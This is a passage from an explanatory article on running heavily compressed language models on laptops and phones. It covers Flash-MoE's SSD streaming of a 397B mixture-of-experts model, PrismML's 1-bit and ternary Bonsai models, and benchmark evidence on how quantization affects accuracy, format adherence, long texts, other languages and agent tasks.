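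## Demonstrations: large models on phones and laptops

In March 2023, days after Gerganov released llama.cpp, Artem Andreenko ran the 7B Llama model on a Raspberry Pi 4, a single-board computer with 4 GB of memory, at about ten seconds per token. Others ran it slowly on a Google Pixel phone. In January 2025 Unsloth shrank DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights, from 720 GB to 131 GB, or about 1.6 effective bits per weight. Storing every layer at such low precision made the model loop endlessly or write gibberish, so Unsloth kept the attention layers and a few others at higher precision and used very low precision only for the experts, which make up most of the file. The compressed model could run, very slowly, on a computer with 20 GB of memory, because llama.cpp can leave part of a model on disk and read it when needed.

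Later demonstrations have used larger models on laptops and more heavily compressed ones on phones. Each is best read as a single case, with attention to the exact model, the device, the speed and whatever its maker gave up to achieve the result.

### Flash-MoE: a 397B model on a 48 GB laptop

*Autoresearching Apple's "LLM in a Flash" to run Qwen 397B locally* (Willison, 2026) describes how Dan Woods got Qwen3.5-397B-A17B running on a MacBook Pro with an M3 Max chip and 48 GB of memory. Even with its experts at 4 bits, the model takes up 209 GB, more than four times the laptop's memory. Woods left the experts on the laptop's solid-state drive and wrote a program, Flash-MoE, that reads the ones used for each token.

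The idea came from *LLM in a flash*, a 2023 paper by Apple researchers on running models too large for a device's memory. They advised reading less data from storage and reading it in large contiguous blocks, which a drive delivers faster than small scattered ones. A mixture-of-experts model suits this approach because most of its experts are unused for any given token and each one can be stored as a single block of several megabytes.

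Woods gave the paper to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and had it run about 90 experiments to look for a faster program. Claude also wrote most of the paper describing the results. According to Woods's project notes, which fiveangle's *Flashchat* reproduces on GitHub, the whole effort took 24 hours.

Only 5.5 GB of the model stays in memory. This is everything except the experts, including the attention layers and the routing component. The rest of the model has 60 layers with 512 experts each. Flash-MoE uses four experts in each layer, and at 4 bits an expert takes about 6.75 MB:

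data per token = 60 layers × 4 experts × 6.75 MB = 1.62 GB

Woods measured the SSD's read speed at 17.5 GB per second. At that speed, reading the 1.62 GB needed for each token would take 93 milliseconds, which would limit the program to 10.8 tokens per second even if the calculations took no time. In practice, the reads took 2.41 milliseconds per layer, or 145 of the 257 milliseconds spent on each token. The program therefore ran at 3.9 tokens per second until a better arithmetic routine raised its speed to 4.36.

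The reads were slower than the drive's measured speed implies, even though most of the data came from memory. macOS keeps recently read file data in spare memory, about 35 GB in this case, and Woods reports that this cache supplied about 71% of the experts. One likely reason is that a layer has to wait for all four of its experts. If each expert independently has a 71% chance of being in the cache, all four will be there only about a quarter of the time (0.71⁴ ≈ 0.25), and the layer has to wait for the drive the rest of the time. The measured 17.5 GB per second is also more than double what MacBook drives of that generation usually reach, so the speed test itself may have read some cached data.

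Many of the experiments tried to hide or shorten the reading time, and most of those failed. Fetching experts while the graphics processor was calculating slowed the processor by 73%, because on Apple's chips it shares a memory controller with the SSD. Guessing which experts the next token would need worked a quarter of the time and slowed the program by 18%. Compressing the experts further added more decompression time than it saved in reading time. Speculative decoding gave no net speedup, because every drafted token needs its own experts. One of the largest gains, 38%, came from deleting the project's own cache and letting macOS handle caching.

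### Why the reported speeds differ

Accounts of Flash-MoE give speeds from about 4.4 to more than 5.5 tokens per second. The difference comes from the precision of the experts.

| Version | Size on disk | Data per token | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit experts, original arithmetic | 209 GB | 1.62 GB | 3.90 |
| 4-bit experts, faster arithmetic | 209 GB | 1.62 GB | 4.36 |
| 2-bit experts | 120 GB | 0.94 GB | 5.74 |

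Willison first reported "5.5+" tokens per second for the 2-bit version, then added an update with 4.36 for the 4-bit one, rounded to 4.4 in Woods's notes. The 7.05 figure in the same notes is the peak for a single token when the cache happened to be warm. Reading 42% less data should save about 61 of the 145 milliseconds spent reading, close to the measured saving of 55. The other calculations took as long as before, so the speed rose by only a third.

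Woods switched to 4 bits because the 2-bit version broke tool calling, in which a model writes a structured request for another program to carry out. The 2-bit model put backslashes where the format requires quotation marks. The receiving program can't parse that, though a person might hardly notice it. Claude had described the 2-bit output in its write-up as "indistinguishable from 4-bit for these evaluations". Willison had already called the write-up's description of those evaluations "quite thin".

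### Four experts instead of ten

Qwen3.5-397B-A17B normally uses ten experts per layer, plus one that every token shares. Besides quantizing the model, Flash-MoE compromised by cutting the ten to four.

The routing component scores all 512 experts for each token. The model runs the ten highest-scoring experts and adds up their outputs, giving more weight to those with higher scores. Suppose the ten weights were 0.25, 0.18, 0.14, 0.11, 0.09, 0.07, 0.05, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.03. The top four add up to 0.68. If the program keeps only those and scales them up to add to 1, the strongest expert's share rises from 0.25 to 0.37, and the other six contribute nothing. Alibaba trained every later layer on sums of ten outputs, so each now receives slightly different input from what it was trained on. The harm depends on how unevenly the scores are spread, which varies by token and layer.

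Using four experts per token instead of ten makes the model much faster. With ten, it would read 4.05 GB per token. If reading time grew in proportion, each token would take about 0.47 seconds, and the original 4-bit version would slow from 3.9 tokens per second to about 2.1. The "17B" in the model's name counts the weights used with all ten experts. With four, the model uses about 13 billion weights per token.

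Woods settled on four experts because quality dropped most at three. This is some evidence that four is tolerable, but it comes from the same limited evaluations that missed the tool-calling fault. Alibaba's published scores are for the model with ten experts, so they can't replace a proper test of this version.

People with more memory can avoid most of these compromises. In *Flash-MoE*, a Hacker News discussion of the project, a commenter called tarruda reported running the same model at about 20 tokens per second on an M1 Ultra, an older Apple desktop chip. The file averaged about 2.5 bits per weight, small enough to fit in memory on a machine with 128 GB. In tarruda's tests, the model scored 82% on GPQA Diamond, a standard set of graduate-level science questions. Woods's laptop had well under half that memory and ran the model at about a fifth of the speed.

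### The same method on an iPhone, and with a trillion weights

Other hobbyists took up the method within days. On 24 March Willison (2026) reported that a developer known as anemll had run the 397B model on an iPhone at 0.6 tokens per second. At that speed a 200-word answer takes about seven and a half minutes. If the model first writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning, as models of this kind often do, the user waits almost an hour before the answer begins.

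The phone, an iPhone 17 Pro, has 12 GB of memory, and its storage is much slower than a MacBook's. At the 5 GB per second that *Lever* gives for phone flash, reading four 4-bit experts per layer would take about 0.3 seconds per token, and reading ten would take 0.8. The phone took 1.7 seconds per token, and a shortage of memory may account for much of the difference. If the phone version kept the same 5.5 GB of non-expert weights, they would nearly fill the 6 GB or so that one app can use, leaving little room to cache experts. iOS might also have had to reread some of the non-expert weights from flash.

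Commenters in the Hacker News thread *iPhone 17 Pro Demonstrated Running a 400B LLM* argued about whether a model needs all its experts. One thought the run proved that some are rarely needed. Another, Aurornis, replied that the phone was just loading experts on demand, and that models with experts removed produce poor output. Woods's figures suggest that both were partly right. His cache could hold between a sixth and a third of the expert data, depending on precision, yet it served 71% of the requests, so the model uses some experts much more than others. But it still needed uncached experts in most layers, and an expert that is rarely used in one conversation may be essential in another.

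The largest model in this group is Kimi K2.5, a trillion-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Willison noted that a user called seikixtc had run it on an M2 Max MacBook Pro with 96 GB of memory, and that Daniel Isaac had then reached about 1.7 tokens per second on an M4 Max with 128 GB. The model takes up about 500 GB at 4 bits per weight, so neither machine could hold much more than a quarter of it in memory.

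The model requires much more reading per token than Qwen. Its page, *Kimi K2.5*, lists 384 experts per layer, and each token uses eight of these plus a shared one. Each expert consists of three tables of 7,168 × 2,048 numbers, or 44 million weights, which take up 22 MB at 4 bits each. Eight experts in each of 60 layers come to 10.6 GB per token. At 1.7 tokens per second, the laptop would have to read 18 GB of expert data every second, which is too much for its drive alone. Either the 128 GB of memory supplied much of this data, or the run used fewer experts or fewer bits than this calculation assumes.

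### Bonsai 27B on an iPhone

PrismML took the opposite approach with Bonsai 27B in July 2026, compressing a medium-sized dense model to fit entirely in a phone's memory instead of leaving a huge model in storage. Streaming a dense model from flash would be far too slow. The 1-bit version takes 3.9 GB, which fits within the limit of about 6 GB that a 12 GB iPhone sets for an app.

The fit is tighter than those two numbers suggest. PrismML published its measurements with the model, and thoddnn's *Bonsai-27B-mlx-1bit* includes them in a user's copy of the release. They give the peak memory for the weights, the KV cache and everything else needed to generate text, with the cache at full precision:

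| Version of the 1-bit model | 4,000 tokens of text | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp (GGUF) | 5.2 GB | 5.6 GB | 11.6 GB |
| Apple MLX | 5.9 GB | 6.3 GB | 12.2 GB |

PrismML's iPhone test used MLX, whose slightly less compact format brings the weights to 4.2 GB. This version comes within 0.1 GB of the 6 GB limit at 4,000 tokens and exceeds it at 10,000. By the same figures, the limit leaves room for about 5,600 tokens of text, or about 23,000 if the software stores the cache at 4 bits, which is enough for a conversation or a long article. The 262,000-token maximum that PrismML advertises needs about 9.4 GB even with a compressed cache, so it applies to laptops.

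The part of the model that processes images takes another 0.63 GB of memory, and the software loads it only when an image arrives. An MLX app already using close to 6 GB would have to free some memory first. PrismML's announcement includes a video of the model working with images on an iPhone 17 Pro Max, captioned "Demo Mode: Cached & Prefilled Image Context". This suggests that the software had processed the images in advance, so the video shows how fast the phone writes an answer but not the wait before it starts. PrismML measured prompt processing on the phone at 111 tokens per second, so a 5,000-token document would take about 45 seconds, and running the image model would add to that time.

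PrismML is a start-up, and the phone demonstration is part of its sales effort. The Decoder's *Bonsai 27B is a full open reasoning model* cites a CNBC report that Apple and other companies were testing PrismML's technology, in talks that its chief executive, Babak Hassibi, called "very early". PrismML therefore has a reason to choose flattering conditions, but also a reason to be accurate about anything a prospective customer can check. Anyone with a suitable phone can check the speed, because the weights are free to download.

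### Heat and battery

Phones have no fans, so their chips slow down when they get too hot, which is called throttling. A short video can therefore make a phone look faster than it is in longer use. PrismML measured 11.0 tokens per second from a cold start and 10.8 during a continuous run on battery, a 2% loss that is small for a phone under constant load. The Decoder, citing the company's white paper, reports that throttling began after a little over five minutes.

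Training is much harder on a phone. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) describes a phone that processed 166 training tokens per second when cold. In five complete runs with the phone plugged in, it slowed to 83 to 89 tokens per second and never recovered. Pausing after every step cooled the phone and made each step faster, but each second of pause saved only about half a second of calculation. As a result, an hour of training covered 8 or 9% fewer steps with one-second pauses than with none, and more than 20% fewer with three-second pauses.

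The two results don't necessarily conflict. Training probably produces more heat than generating text, because it keeps the processor's arithmetic units busy, while generation leaves them waiting for memory much of the time. Charging the battery also adds heat. Someone who generates text for a few minutes at a time may barely notice throttling, but someone who fine-tunes a model on a phone should expect about half the advertised speed.

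PrismML also reports 672 generated tokens for each 1% of battery, or about 67,000 on a full charge. At 10.8 tokens per second, continuous use would empty the battery in about an hour and three quarters. An answer with 3,000 tokens of reasoning would take more than four and a half minutes and use 4.5% of the charge. That is acceptable for an occasional hard question but a serious problem for the agents that PrismML promotes, which may call the model hundreds of times for one task.

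The battery figure is also less certain than the speed. PrismML calls it an approximate estimate and did not use a hardware meter. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026), a study of energy use by models on phones, explains that software estimates can drift from true consumption during long runs, because throttling keeps changing the processor's speed and the estimates don't account for how heat affects power. Throttling can also increase the total energy used, since the phone takes longer to finish the same work. The study kept its phones at 22–28°C and let them cool for 200 seconds between tests, conditions that a phone in a pocket or in the sun doesn't have.

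### What Bonsai 2 changed

PrismML replaced the model in September 2026 but did not repeat the phone demonstration. *Introducing Bonsai 2 27B* describes a 5.9 GB ternary model with 1.76 effective bits per weight, made from Qwen3.8-27B, a newer Alibaba model. It is about the same size as the first ternary version, so it would nearly fill the memory available to an app on a 12 GB iPhone, before counting the cache and buffers. PrismML released it for laptops and graphics cards and gave speeds only for those.

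The main improvement was in quality. The new model kept 98.2% of the full-precision model's average benchmark score, according to PrismML, up from 95% for the earlier ternary version. The ternary model's speed rose from 134 to 143 tokens per second on an NVIDIA RTX 5090 graphics card but fell from 58 to 46.8 on Apple's M5 Max. These speeds are all "up to" figures and may not come from identical set-ups. For the older 1-bit model on an M5 Max, PrismML reports 87 tokens per second in its announcement but 66.4 in its model notes.

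In October PrismML released much smaller models for phones. *Ternary Bonsai 2 系列 AI 模型登场*, from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, lists ternary versions with 2, 4 and 9 billion weights, the largest taking about 2 GB. PrismML says the 9B model generates up to 34 tokens per second on an iPhone 18 Pro Max. This is about three times the speed of the 27B model on the previous year's phone, and the 9B model leaves far more memory for the user's text.

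Bonsai 2.5, another 27B ternary model, followed in November. IT之家's *约 1/9 体积保留 93.7% 编程能力* lists iPhones among the devices that can run it, although at 5.9 GB it is also a tight fit in the memory of a 12 GB phone. PrismML's figures for the release also show that Bonsai 2's 98.2% average had hidden a large loss in the kind of work for which PrismML was recommending the model. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real software faults over many steps, Bonsai 2 had scored 60.8 against 80.6 for the full-precision model. Bonsai 2.5 raised this to 75.6.

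### From one machine to everyday use

A working run proves that a model can run on a device, but not that its answers are good or that the device will still perform well after an hour. One person's success is also weak evidence of what most people can do. Woods had a laptop with 48 GB of memory, about 215 GB of free storage and a coding agent to write the program, and Bonsai 27B needs one of the most expensive phones on sale.

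The tests in Lasn's *What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026* (2026), run on a MacBook Pro in November, look more like ordinary home use. Lasn tried three sizes of Google's Gemma 4 in llama.cpp and wrote down the right answers before any model saw the questions. With its reasoning mode off, the smallest model passed 80 of the 87 checks that all three attempted, and the largest, whose file is three times the size, passed 84. The models handled routine jobs such as tool calls and extracting data from sentences almost perfectly. The smallest model, the only one to take every test, was much less reliable at precise work. It got only two of six regular expressions (patterns for searching text) right without reasoning, and three with it.

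Reasoning also slowed the models down without reliably improving their answers. On ten small programming tasks, the largest model wrote ten working functions in 51 seconds with reasoning off. With reasoning on, it took 14 minutes and only five functions worked.

Lasn's machine, with an M4 Max chip and 36 GB of memory, is still better than most. Even so, the two larger models missed 51 of the 138 planned checks because by then other programs had left only 6 to 11 GB of memory free. Lasn recommends the smallest of the three models for a Mac with 16 GB.

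## Benchmark tests of compressed models

Testers measure how much compression degrades a model by giving the same questions to the full-precision original and its compressed copies. On standard tests, copies with about 4.5 to 5 effective bits per weight usually score within about a point of the original, and the losses grow quickly below 4 bits. But most of these tests use short English questions with answers that a program can mark, and performance on other kinds of tasks can suffer more.

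### One 8B model in 13 formats

Advice on which llama.cpp format to choose has mostly come from anecdotes and from perplexity figures for various models. To compare the formats on equal terms, Kurt used llama.cpp's own tool to make 13 quantized versions of one 16-bit file of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model from 2024, and ran each through the same five benchmarks. GSM8K contains grade-school mathematics problems, and MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a short passage, and TruthfulQA contains questions that are easy to answer with a common misconception. Kurt also measured perplexity on Wikipedia text.

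These are the original, the 3-bit and 4-bit versions, and two of the larger ones. The effective bits follow from Kurt's file sizes.

| Format | Effective bits | GSM8K | IFEval | MMLU | Average of all five | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 16 | 77.63 | 78.93 | 63.50 | 69.47 | 7.32 |
| Q8_0 | 8.5 | 77.48 | 78.79 | 63.43 | 69.41 | 7.33 |
| Q5_0 | 5.6 | 79.08 | 80.14 | 63.18 | 69.92 | 7.43 |
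| Q4_1 | 5.1 | 76.04 | 78.45 | 63.17 | 68.79 | 7.72 |
| Q4_K_M | 4.9 | 77.41 | 79.06 | 62.43 | 69.15 | 7.56 |
| Q4_K_S | 4.7 | 77.33 | 80.26 | 62.06 | 69.17 | 7.62 |
| Q4_0 | 4.6 | 75.66 | 77.46 | 62.20 | 67.98 | 7.74 |
| Q3_K_L | 4.3 | 74.07 | 79.14 | 62.31 | 68.78 | 7.81 |
| Q3_K_M | 4.0 | 73.16 | 77.19 | 62.01 | 68.07 | 7.96 |
| Q3_K_S | 3.6 | 68.31 | 73.89 | 59.31 | 65.49 | 8.96 |

The two 4-bit K-quants lost only 0.3 points on average, while the older Q4_0 lost 1.5 at almost the same size. Going from 16 bits to 4.0 lowered the average score by 1.4 points in all, and removing another 0.4 bits lowered it by 2.6 more.

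Scores fell most on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, where the smallest 3-bit version lost 9.3 points, compared with 0.6 on HellaSwag. Its score on MMLU's science and mathematics questions barely fell, from 50.71 to 50.36. The drop was probably larger on GSM8K because the model has to write out several steps, any of which can go wrong, while on MMLU it only has to choose a letter.

Kurt gives a standard error of about 1.15 points for a GSM8K score, so two equally good versions in the table could easily differ by two points. Q5_0 scored higher than the original, but Kurt warns that such gains may be noise. The 9.3-point loss is much too large to be chance.

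The study shows where serious losses begin for this model and which formats perform well for their size. It is less informative about larger models, which tend to tolerate compression better, and about mixture-of-experts models and models that reason at length. Kurt's command for making the files also didn't use an importance matrix, so the 3-bit files people share now may be better than the ones tested.

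### Bonsai 27B's losses by ability

PrismML published scores for both versions of Bonsai 27B on 15 benchmarks, with the models' reasoning mode on:

| Ability | Number of benchmarks | Qwen3.6-27B | Ternary | 1-bit | Loss at 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 95.3 | 93.4 | 91.7 | 3.6 |
| Coding | 3 | 88.7 | 86.0 | 81.9 | 6.8 |
| Agent tasks and tool calling | 2 | 80.0 | 74.0 | 66.0 | 14.0 |
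| Following instructions | 2 | 78.4 | 71.8 | 65.8 | 12.6 |
| Knowledge and science | 2 | 83.1 | 77.0 | 73.4 | 9.7 |
| Vision | 2 | 72.6 | 65.2 | 59.6 | 13.0 |
| Overall | 15 | 85.0 | 80.5 | 76.1 | 8.9 |

These are strong results for a model with about a fourteenth of the original's bits. The Decoder reports that a conventional "2-bit" build of the same model scored 72.7 in PrismML's tests, although it is more than twice the size of the 1-bit version.

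PrismML's description of the table understates the losses in tool calling. The company wrote that mathematics and coding were "nearly untouched" and that tool calling "stays within a few points of full precision". The ternary version lost 6 points on tool calling, which is arguably more than a few. The 1-bit version for phones lost 14, more than on any other ability. PrismML recommends the models for agents, which depend on tool calls.

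"Nearly untouched" is also doubtful for mathematics, because the original model was already close to the maximum score. The original model got 4.7% of the mathematics problems wrong and the 1-bit version got 8.3% wrong. Errors therefore rose by about three-quarters, which matters to a user who relies on each answer. By this measure mathematics did no better than tool calling, where errors rose by 70%, even though tool calling lost almost four times as many points.

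The overall average also slightly understates the compressed models' losses, because seven of the 15 benchmarks test mathematics or coding, the two abilities that declined least. If each of the six abilities counted equally, the 1-bit version's loss would be 10 points instead of 8.9.

The ternary successor, Bonsai 2, came much closer to the model it was compressed from. PrismML reported an overall score of 83.9, against 85.4 for the full-precision Qwen3.8-27B, and a tool-calling score of 77.57 against 79.74. Part of the apparent improvement over the first Bonsai could come from the tests, because PrismML replaced all the vision benchmarks and several others. The method of testing can also affect scores. On two instruction-following benchmarks with the same names, PrismML gave Qwen3.6-27B, the model compressed to make the first Bonsai, 78.4 in July and 74.53 in September, although its weights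 had not changed. That difference is more than twice Bonsai 2's reported overall loss.

### A trial by an outside user

*Bonsai 2 vs Qwen3.8-27B on an RTX 3090* (Bartlett, 2026) compared Bonsai 2 with the 4-bit file of Qwen3.8-27B that most people download. The test came from Bartlett's own agent, which sorts each incoming message before acting on it. For each of 47 messages, the model chose a tool, a mode and a scope, from four options each. Bartlett turned reasoning off and used the same program and prompts for both models.

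| | 4-bit file (17.9 GB) | Bonsai 2 (7.2 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| All three correct | 19 | 12 |
| Tool correct | 28 | 28 |
| Mode correct | 24 | 27 |
| Scope correct | 28 | 18 |

Bonsai 2 matched the larger file on tools and did slightly better on modes, so its lower total came entirely from scope. In most of its scope errors (23 cases), it chose "facts" when the right answer involved the current session or everything. Bartlett interprets this to mean that the model had become worse at noticing when a message refers to something said earlier.

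With 47 messages, chance could explain the difference between 19 and 12, but it is less likely to explain 23 errors in the same direction. The trial doesn't contradict PrismML's scores, which are for models with reasoning on and don't include a task like this one. But it shows how a model can keep 98% of its average score and still be much worse at the task a particular user needs.

Outside comparisons don't always measure the effects of compression. In *Ternary Bonsai 2.5*, Langner (2026) judges that the newest Bonsai can't compete with the large cloud models. But Langner cites measurements of the uncompressed Qwen3.8-27B by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, and these show the limits of the original model.

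### Answers that change while the score doesn't

An accuracy score counts right answers without recording which ones they were. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right. Its compressed copy gets 40 of those wrong but gets 35 right that the original missed. The score falls only from 80% to 79.5%, although 75 answers have changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

Abhinav Dutta and colleagues named these changes "flips" in *Accuracy Is Not All You Need* (2024). They compared models before and after several kinds of compression and found many flips even where accuracy had hardly changed. In Bartlett's results, for example, Bonsai 2 got the mode field right on five messages that the 4-bit file got wrong, and the reverse happened on two, for a net gain of three.

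Flips happen because a model picks whichever option has the highest probability. If the original gives one option 80% and the next 10%, rounding errors in the weights are unlikely to change the order, but if it gives them 41% and 39%, a slight shift is enough. Flips should therefore be most common on questions where the original was nearly guessing. If as many answers change from wrong to right as from right to wrong, flips may not matter to someone who only wants a certain number of right answers. They matter more to someone who has tested the original on a particular job and expects the compressed copy to behave in the same way. Dutta and colleagues also found that models with many flips did worse than their originals in open-ended conversation.

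Kurt's full results for GSM8K show a related change that is not visible in the main scores. Kurt marked every answer by two methods. The lenient one, used in the table above, finds the final number anywhere in the model's response, while the strict one accepts the answer only in the expected format.

| Version | Correct, any format | Correct, expected format |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 77.63 | 24.64 |
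| Q5_0 | 79.08 | 37.68 |
| Q4_K_M | 77.41 | 14.48 |
| Q3_K_M | 73.16 | 9.86 |
| Q3_K_S | 68.31 | 22.14 |

At 4 bits the model solved as many problems as before but used the expected format far less often. The 5-bit version used it far more often. The standard errors were about one point, so these differences are too large to be chance, but use of the format didn't consistently rise or fall with the number of bits. A person reading the answers would barely notice the change, but in a program that accepts only the expected format, the 4-bit version's success rate would be two-fifths lower. The broken tool calls in Woods's 2-bit version of Qwen were a more extreme case of the same problem.

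### Perplexity, divergence and benchmarks

People who compress models disagree about how to measure the damage. The traditional measure is perplexity. Software runs the model through a text and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p(actual next token))

A perplexity of 7.32 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 7.32 equally likely tokens. Measuring perplexity requires no questions or marking, and a long text provides enough tokens to reveal small differences clearly. In Kurt's results, perplexity improves with every step up in size from the smallest K-quant to the largest and then to Q8_0, while the benchmark average rises and falls.

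Perplexity measures only the probability a model gives to the token that actually comes next, so it can miss changes in the probabilities of other tokens. In this example, adapted from *Why Maybe We're Measuring LLM Compression Wrong*, the next word in the test text is "mat".

| Possible next word | Original | Compressed |
|---|---|---|
| mat | 40% | 40% |
| rug | 30% | 42% |
| floor | 10% | 3% |
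| anything else | 20% | 15% |

Perplexity treats the two models as identical here, because both gave "mat" 40%. But the compressed model would now write "rug". Kullback–Leibler divergence, often shortened to KL divergence, compares all the probabilities. If p is the original's probability for a token and q is the compressed model's, then:

divergence = sum over all tokens of p × ln(p ÷ q)

In the example, the divergence is 0.30 × ln(0.30 ÷ 0.42) + 0.10 × ln(0.10 ÷ 0.03) + 0.20 × ln(0.20 ÷ 0.15), or about 0.077, and "mat" adds nothing. Two identical models would have a divergence of zero. In *GGUF Quantization Quality Benchmark*, localbench prefers divergence to perplexity because two models can have similar perplexity but very different probabilities.

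A simpler measure in llama.cpp's *Perplexity* documentation is how often both models rank the same token first. Models that usually agree on single tokens can still produce different answers. If two models agreed 99% of the time, with each disagreement independent of the others, and always wrote their top choice, they would produce the same 500-token answer less than 1% of the time (0.99^500 ≈ 0.007). Answers with different wording might still mean the same thing.

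Averages can hide rare failures in these measures too. *measuring model quantisation quality with kl divergence* (2026) compares six builds of Qwen3.6-27B with the 16-bit original, using 65,536 tokens of Wikipedia text for each. It reports the average divergence, the 95th and 99th percentiles, and the largest divergence on any token. A build that is almost perfect on most tokens but badly wrong on one in a thousand could have a low average and still fail often at long tasks.

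Divergence counts every change from the original model as damage, even one that improves an answer. Bonsai 2 scored 82.66 on following instructions, slightly above its original's 81.25, and a measure of distance from the original could not show such an improvement. Divergence also depends on the test text. Wikipedia articles contain few tool calls and little conversation. Some people also use Wikipedia text to make their importance matrices, which can make the resulting files look better in this test than they are.

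Benchmarks measure what users want more directly, but only if the questions are neither too easy nor too hard. The original model already scores near the maximum on PrismML's mathematics tests, so a large relative rise in errors lowers the score by only a few points. Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026), in *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, had the opposite problem, with questions that were too hard. They tested five models of 7B to 8B parameters, including the one Kurt used, on medical questions at 16, 8 and 4 bits. At 8 bits, no model lost more than 1.9% of its score on the multiple-choice tests. At 4 bits, Llama-3.1-8B lost 0.4% of its score on one set of exam questions, MedQA, and 11.2% on another, MedMCQA.

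They conclude that broad knowledge is more fragile than focused reasoning, but Llama's 11.2% loss on MedMCQA may have little to do with medical knowledge. The questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and Llama scored 17.8% at full precision and 15.8% at 4 bits. Scores this low suggest that the marking program failed to recognise many answers, or that the model favoured certain letters. The third multiple-choice test, for hallucinations, has two equally common answers. One model scored exactly 50% at every precision, and compression would not be expected to lower the score of a model that is already guessing.

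Twagirayezu and Mitra also tested open-ended answers, using 150 medical conversations. Llama's score fell from 0.494 to 0.380 at 4 bits, a loss of 23%, although the same compression had barely affected its MedQA score. Each model graded its own answers, so the 4-bit version may have written worse answers, graded more harshly, or both. Another model's score rose by 9.3%, which the researchers attribute to the grading.

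Divergence is good for choosing between two files made from the same model, because it detects differences that a benchmark of a thousand questions would miss. Whether those differences matter in use depends on the task, and tests that resemble the task give the best evidence.

### Reasoning, long texts, other languages and agents

In *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025), Ruikang Liu and colleagues tested compressed versions of models that reason at length before answering, using problems in mathematics, science and programming. With the best methods, storing the weights in 4 bits barely lowered scores. Lower precision reduced them significantly, by an amount that depended on the size of the model and the difficulty of the task. The researchers had expected compressed models to write longer chains of reasoning, perhaps to recover from their own mistakes, but found no such increase.

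Long texts seem to be harder for compressed models. In *Does Quantization Affect Models' Performance on Long-Context Tasks?* (2025), Anmol Mekala and colleagues gave five Llama and Qwen models inputs of more than 64,000 tokens. Accuracy fell by about 0.8% on average at 8 bits, but by as much as 59% at 4 bits. Results varied greatly between models. With one 4-bit method, Qwen-2.5 72B lost little accuracy, while Llama-3.1 70B lost 32% on the same task. A hobbyist who picks a 4-bit model because it does well on short questions could find that it handles long documents badly.

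The losses in that study tended to be larger when the input was not in English. Kelly Marchisio and colleagues found a similar pattern in *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (2024), with the greatest harm in languages that don't use the Latin alphabet. Automatic tests also missed much of the harm. In Japanese, scores fell by an average of 1.7% on those tests, but by 16% when people judged the answers to realistic requests. Models learn less common languages from less text, and importance matrices made from English samples may not help with those languages.

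*Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?* (2025), by Peijie Dong and colleagues, found that 4-bit quantization reduced agents' scores for planning and tool use by 1% to 3% but cut their accuracy in realistic applications by 10% to 15%. Bonsai 2 had a similar but larger gap, losing about 2 points on PrismML's tool-calling tests and almost 20 on the longer tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

Arithmetic explains how both results can be true. If a task succeeds only when every step does, then:

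chance of success = (1 − chance of a fatal error per step)^steps

If a task takes 50 steps, the original's success rate of 80.6% implies a fatal error in 0.43% of steps, and Bonsai 2's rate of 60.8% implies 0.99%. An increase of about half a percentage point per step would explain the whole loss, and a test of single calls would hardly detect it. The formula is only a rough guide, because real agents can notice and correct some mistakes, but it explains why a model can seem nearly unharmed in short tests and fail much more often on long jobs.

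### A bigger model or more bits

Many hobbyists follow the rule that, for a given file size, a larger model at fewer bits beats a smaller one at more bits. Tim Dettmers and Luke Zettlemoyer gave this rule early support in *The Case for 4-bit Precision* (2023), with more than 35,000 experiments. For a fixed total number of bits, the best choice was almost always the largest model that fit at 4 bits per weight. Going below 4 bits to fit a larger model was generally worse than using a smaller one. They tested models that predate Llama and were trained on much less text than current ones.

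Kurt's results allow a rough check on newer models. Meta's published scores give Llama 3.1 8B's lead over Llama 3.2 3B at full precision, and Kurt's tests show how much of that lead compression removes. At 8 bits, the 3B model would take about 3.4 GB and should lose almost nothing. The 8B model takes 3.7 GB in the smallest 3-bit format and 4.9 GB in Q4_K_M.

| Benchmark | 8B model's lead at full precision | Lead left at Q4_K_M | Lead left at Q3_K_S |
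|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 6.8 | 6.6 | −2.5 |
| IFEval | 3.0 | 3.1 | −2.0 |
| MMLU | 6.0 | 4.9 | 1.8 |

The rule works well down to 4 bits. At Q4_K_M the 8B model keeps nearly all of its lead and takes up 4.9 GB, less than the 6.4 GB the 3B model would need at 16 bits. At Q3_K_S the lead is gone, and the 3B model would probably be better at mathematics and following instructions. Meta and Kurt used different versions of these tests, so a difference of two points is too small to show which model is better.

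Training a model to tolerate low precision could move the threshold well below 4 bits, and PrismML's results suggest that it has. But the company's comparisons don't test the rule. PrismML points out that its 1-bit Bonsai 27B is smaller than a 2B model at full precision, but few people short of memory would run a 2B model that way. A better test would compare the 3.9 GB Bonsai file with a model of about 7B parameters at 4.5 bits, which is about the same size.

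PrismML's preferred measure, "intelligence density", doesn't settle the question either. The published values fit the negative base-2 logarithm of the error rate, divided by the size in gigabytes. The 1-bit model has a 23.9% error rate and a size of 3.9 GB, which gives a density of 0.53, more than ten times the full-precision model's. Dividing by size favors small files so heavily that a 3.9 GB model scoring 13% on the benchmarks would have the same density as the full-precision model, which scores 85%. PrismML's chart of this measure includes only Bonsai and other models of about 27B parameters, and omits the smaller models that a phone owner could run instead.

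## Fine-tuning at home: the method, and tests of what it adds

Compression at best preserves what a model can already do. People who want something different from a model, such as answers in a fixed format or better Ukrainian, have to train it further. LoRA and related methods make this possible on a single graphics card. Fine-tuning reliably changes how a model behaves, but researchers disagree about how often it gives the model a new ability.

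### Why training takes more memory than running

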